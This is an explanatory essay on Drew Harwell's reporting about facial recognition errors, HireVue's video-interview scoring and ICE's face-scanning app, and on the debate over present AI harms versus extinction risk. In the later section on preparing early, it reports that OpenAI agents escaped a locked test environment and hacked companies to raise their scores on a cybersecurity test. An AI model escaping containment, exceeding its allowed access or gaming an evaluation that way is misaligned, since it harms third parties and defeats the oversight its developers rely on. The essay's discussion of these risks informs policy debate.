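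The gap in false-match rates between groups remains large. In NIST's March 2025 data, the top system wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000. Across the top ten systems, the rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. Estimates for narrow groups are noisy, and mislabeled photographs can inflate them. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the federation privately that the racial gap in practice is only about 1.5-fold, but outsiders can examine the tests behind NIST's figures.

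According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, these gaps appear even in good photographs and carry over to searches that work by making many one-to-one comparisons. Police often have much worse pictures. One leading system missed about one match in 500 when comparing mug shots, but about one in 30 when searching visa photographs for a face captured at a kiosk. Surveillance footage can be even harder to match.

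By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been tied to mistaken face matches, and most of the people arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded man. Police also steered the crime victim toward identifying him, which they later admitted was improper and which better software would not have fixed. The searches also help police. New York City's police made 2,878 arrests using facial recognition in the first five years they had it, according to the Federation of American Scientists, although an arrest count doesn't show how many of those people were guilty.

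States and cities have begun to restrict facial recognition searches. Utah, where records Harwell reported on showed agents requesting searches by email, now requires police to get a warrant, as does Montana. Maryland lets police use the technology only for certain serious crimes and requires that defense lawyers be told about its use. San Francisco and Boston have banned their police from using it.

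### HireVue's interview scores

Harwell's *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (October 2019) examined HireVue, a Utah company whose software scored video interviews. More than 100 employers used the scoring system, which had assessed over a million applicants.

Applicants answered about half a dozen questions on camera in 30 minutes. HireVue said each recording could yield up to 500,000 data points. Facial movements could account for up to 29 percent of an applicant's score, and the applicant's words and voice made up the rest. The software placed applicants in a high, medium or low tier. Employers could still consider people in the lowest tier, but several told Harwell they mostly looked at the top tier.

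To build a test for a job, HireVue had the employer's current workers take the same interview. It compared their answers with measures of their performance, such as sales or how quickly they resolved customer calls, and looked for patterns that distinguished strong workers from weak ones. Because the software learns only from people the employer had already hired, a good candidate who speaks or behaves differently from them may score badly. Half a million data points from one short video don't solve this, because they don't show how other kinds of people would do the job.

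The strongest scientific criticism came from Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who studies emotion. She and four senior scientists had reviewed more than 1,000 papers on facial expressions and found that software could detect a movement such as a frown quite well but was much less reliable at interpreting it. People scowl when they are concentrating or confused, she told Harwell, or "when they have gas". Her evidence concerns the facial part of the score and doesn't show that an applicant's words have no value in predicting performance.

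HireVue's chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, called the criticism uninformed. He argued that human recruiters reject people for their looks or clothes, and that software could remove much of that bias. HireVue said it tested its algorithms for discrimination and trained them on people from many countries. Human interviewers are inconsistent, so the software should be compared with the recruiters it replaces. Outsiders could not make that comparison because HireVue refused to open its system to an independent audit, though Larsen said the company was exploring the use of an auditor.

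Hilton, a HireVue customer, said its average hiring time had fallen from six weeks to five days. Unilever credited HireVue with saving 100,000 hours of interviews and about $1 million a year, and said its "diversity hires" had risen by about 16 percent. The savings show that the system was fast, but random selection would also have been fast, and none of these figures measures whether the new employees were better at their jobs. Unilever's diversity figure is more relevant to fairness, but it's hard to say how much of the increase came from the software without knowing what else changed in its recruiting.

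Applicants couldn't see their scores. Nicolette Vartuli, a college senior who did not get an investment banking job, wondered whether she had spoken "a little too naturally". Sheikh Ahmed, applying for bank teller jobs in New York, turned off his air conditioning and worried about his camera angle before taking eight assessments in a day. About a dozen people who took the test, including some who were hired, told the Post they found it alienating.

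The Post corrected one significant error in an early version of the article, which said, based on incorrect information from Goldman Sachs, that the bank used HireVue's automated assessments. Goldman used only the video interviews.

HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped scoring applicants' facial movements, saying they added little to its predictions as its analysis of language improved. It still used software to assess what applicants said. The decision supports critics' doubts about facial scoring, though HireVue attributed it to its own research.

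### Complaints, hiring laws and testimony

The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue on November 6, 2019, two weeks after Harwell's article first appeared. It accused the company of unfair and deceptive practices and called its results "biased, unprovable and not replicable". No public enforcement action against HireVue appears to have followed.

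Illinois passed a law on AI video interviews in August 2019, before Harwell's article appeared. Since January 2020, employers there have had to tell applicants how the software works and get their consent before using it. HireVue supported the measure. State Representative Jaime Andrade Jr., a sponsor, worried that employers might refuse to consider people who said no. Since January 2026, another Illinois law has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups.

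A Maryland law that took effect in October 2020 prohibits employers from using facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. The law defines facial recognition as technology for recognizing or tracking individuals, so it may not cover software that only scores expressions. Neither this law nor the Illinois interview law requires vendors to prove that their scores predict who will do a job well.

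The Maryland legislature's files include a copy of Harwell's HireVue article, printed on March 3, 2020, that was submitted as committee testimony. The file doesn't identify the bill or who submitted the article, but the date and subject suggest that it was the interview bill. Lawmakers therefore had his reporting in front of them, though this is weaker evidence of its influence than a vote or speech citing it would be.

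### Face scanning by immigration agents

Immigration agents can now search for a face with a phone app instead of emailing a state official. In June 2025, 404 Media used leaked emails to reveal that ICE had the app, called Mobile Fortify, which could identify people from a picture of their face or a scan of their fingerprints. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (February 2026) reported that the app drew on federal databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. That is nearly twice the number of photographs the FBI could search in 2019, although many people probably appear more than once. Bloomberg also reported that agents were using the app while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters.

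These searches should be more accurate than many police searches, because a picture taken at arm's length is usually clearer than a frame from a security camera. But the agent who receives the result is already holding the person and has less time to check it than an investigator with a list of leads. A false match could lead to a US citizen being detained or even deported.

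## Present harms and the debate about long-term AI risk

Harwell's AI reporting covers near-term harms, such as a fake sex video of a real woman or an arrest after a false match, rather than long-term AI risk, which could include human extinction. He usually looks for someone the technology has affected, and he can't interview victims of a disaster that hasn't happened.

Harwell does not appear to have said in public what he thinks about extinction, loss of control or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). Poynter's 2024 account of his views mentions none of these. This does not show that he is a skeptic, since his editors asked him to cover privacy and bias, and the Post had other people to write about the longer term. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay on judging unlikely disasters, quotes a 2023 Post article, not written by Harwell, that called extinction from AI "a purely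 hypothetical risk".

### The statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their biggest experiments. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the hazards of language models, and several of its authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Their joint reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, blamed present harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor.

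A shorter statement followed on May 30, saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 invention Harwell had described in his deepfake story, also signed. The press release called it crucial to address the harms people were already suffering, but the statement didn't mention them.

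Sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily M. Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, responded in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They opened with wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, which closely match the subjects Harwell covers. They accused AI companies of using frightening but imaginary scenarios to misdirect regulators, and they called rogue machines a fantasy.

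In a letter that month, 16 women and nonbinary experts also criticized journalists, complaining that technology executives and their public relations departments had defined the threats for the news media (Free Press, *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, 2023). They wanted reporters to consult the communities that AI harms most. Harwell had been interviewing affected people for years, though his stories also give companies a chance to respond.

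VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared a working group's view that both present harms and uncertain future hazards deserve urgent attention.

### The argument that catastrophe crowds out present harm

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from July 2025, argues for putting existing harms first. It reasons that legislators' time and regulators' staff are limited, so using them on a disaster that may never come leaves less for people who need help now.

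Other critics think the companies benefit from the diversion. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives point to possible future harm, which makes today's problems look small and their own expertise indispensable. He contrasts them with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more research into current harm. His example is the European Union's AI Act, a broad law whose targets included documented problems such as discrimination. In September 2023, while officials were negotiating the act, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the language of the extinction statement and praised American companies' voluntary rules. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the act.

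That sequence fits his theory but doesn't prove it. Companies had ordinary commercial reasons to lobby against the act, and the European Union still adopted it in 2024. Kayser-Bril also overstates how new the worry was. A 2016 White House report had discussed superintelligent machines escaping control, though it concluded that the concern should have little effect on policy.

Bender repeated the charge in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports her saying that AI companies want people to worry about a machine that destroys humanity and "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". When Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI, a writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dismissed such announcements as a way to "manufacture public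 trust".

### The argument for preparing early

*Big bang, low bar* rests on the ordinary risk management principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means an average of 80 million deaths. In one survey, machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for outcomes such as extinction, according to Hoes and Gilardi (2025) in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. These estimates are opinions, not measurements, and a big enough imagined disaster can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. But if ignoring the risk led to extinction, nobody could correct the mistake, whereas Congress could pass a deepfake law seven years late and still help later victims.

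The speed of AI progress matters because laws and safety methods take years to develop. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". His position gives him a commercial interest in how governments regulate his competitors, but he was working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed.

AI systems acting outside their developers' control are also less hypothetical than they were in 2023. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment. They reached the internet and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of the companies was Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked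 when she criticized the pause letter. The incident was a near-term harm with identifiable victims. Because it came from the systems' own behavior, it was also an early, small example of what people who worry about the long term fear, though far short of extinction.

Even people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about what to do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor resilience, which means making society better able to withstand failures and attacks. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things worse if AI develops like earlier technologies.

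### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They ran all three online between February and June 2024, the first and third in the United States and the second in both the United States and Britain.

The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another to read five about immediate harms, and a third to read five about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how they were written. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

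The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group of the third experiment considered more likely than existential ones.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted *p*-value |
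|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the many comparisons the researchers made. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. Only the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment looks like distraction, and it just misses that threshold. The third experiment was larger and didn't reproduce it.

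These results are evidence against the idea that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or deepfakes. They are much weaker evidence about legislatures and newsrooms. Each participant saw a handful of headlines once and then answered direct questions about immediate harms, a reminder that busy senators and editors don't get. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

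*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines those larger effects by breaking the claim into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from real harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the first step, which is that ChatGPT's success caused the investment and the investment caused the fear. It finds more merit in the worry about executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves.

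American legislation so far offers little support for the theory that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Congress passed the Take It Down Act against nonconsensual intimate imagery in 2025 and has passed no comparable law on catastrophic AI risk. It might have acted on this imagery sooner if nobody had been talking about extinction, but many other issues also competed for members' attention.

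Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. If they are right, stories like Harwell's could increase support for regulating AI generally, including among people who never think about superintelligence.

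### An earlier version of the dispute, over deepfakes

Researchers had a similar argument about deepfakes. Much of the early alarm concerned elections and faked speeches by politicians. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were pornographic. Henry Ajder, who worked on the study, told the BBC that the debate was all about politics and fraud, and that many people were forgetting the women already being harmed by deepfake pornography.

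Harwell's 2018 story had focused mainly on those women, though it also mentioned political fakery, including a doctored video in which Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, seemed to tear up the Constitution. In the original, she was tearing a paper target.

The story also included a case that was both sexual and political. Someone had put Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist media critic, into a pornographic video that drew more than 30,000 views on Pornhub. Forum users discussed how to confront her with it, and one justified it by writing that "she attacked us first". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint, Sarkeesian told Harwell that people used such videos "to silence women". The scholar Sophie Maddocks similarly argued in a 2020 article that pornographic and political deepfakes have much in common because both can silence critics.

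Lawmakers could address both problems. In 2019, Texas banned certain deceptive election deepfakes, Virginia extended its law on nonconsensual sexual images to cover fakes, and California passed a law on each. But women targeted by sexual deepfakes didn't get federal protection until 2025, so Ajder had reason to worry about where attention was going.

### Causes and remedies

Most of the harms Harwell covers come from how people use AI systems. The man who ordered a deepfake, for example, got what he wanted from the software. Long-term risk also includes deliberate misuse, such as building a biological weapon, but its most distinctive danger is a system that does something its developers didn't want and can't stop.

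| Danger | What goes wrong | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Someone uses a tool to abuse another person | Criminal penalties, removal rules, limits on the tool |
| Wrongful arrest after a face search | Software suggests the wrong person and police trust it | Accuracy tests, warrants, independent evidence |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Someone gets dangerous help from a capable model | Safeguards against misuse, testing before release |
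| Loss of control | A system acts against its developers' intentions | Secure testing, monitoring, slower development |

Present harms and long-term risks call for different remedies. A court can punish someone who makes a deepfake, but legal penalties would do little to stop a runaway program. Research into controlling superintelligence would not help a job applicant who received an interview score with no explanation.

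The remedies for present harms and long-term risks overlap where companies judge their own products. When Harwell wrote about HireVue in 2019, nobody outside the company could check its hiring software. HireVue later hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing to audit its assessments and publicized the results in January 2021. Hanna and Bender complained that outsiders couldn't test OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 because the company wouldn't reveal the model's training data. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what advanced models could do. They asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards that the government, not the companies, would set. They also asked Congress to let states go further.

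The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen. The letter was mainly about catastrophic risk but also mentioned protecting children from chatbots. Groups with different priorities could therefore agree on who should make the rules.

### Slowing down in 2018 and 2026

Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images whom Harwell interviewed in 2018, compared Silicon Valley to a biologist who releases an interesting virus to see what the public does with it. He said the industry had to "understand the harm and slow down on how we deploy technology like this".

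Eight years later, on July 28, 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" itself against new abilities.

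In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access to the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced systems. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

Farid wanted companies to be more careful about releasing tools to the public. The 2026 proposals also cover development, because a system that escapes during testing can do damage before its release. But the proposals would have done little about most of the products in Harwell's stories. Hobbyists could make a deepfake on a home computer in 2018, and neither Clearview nor HireVue needed one of the world's most advanced models. Grok is an exception, since xAI develops such models, and outside testers could have checked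 whether it would undress people in photographs.

Amodei's plans have also met opposition from people who share his fears. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates objected in October that a leaked Anthropic draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November outline met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.
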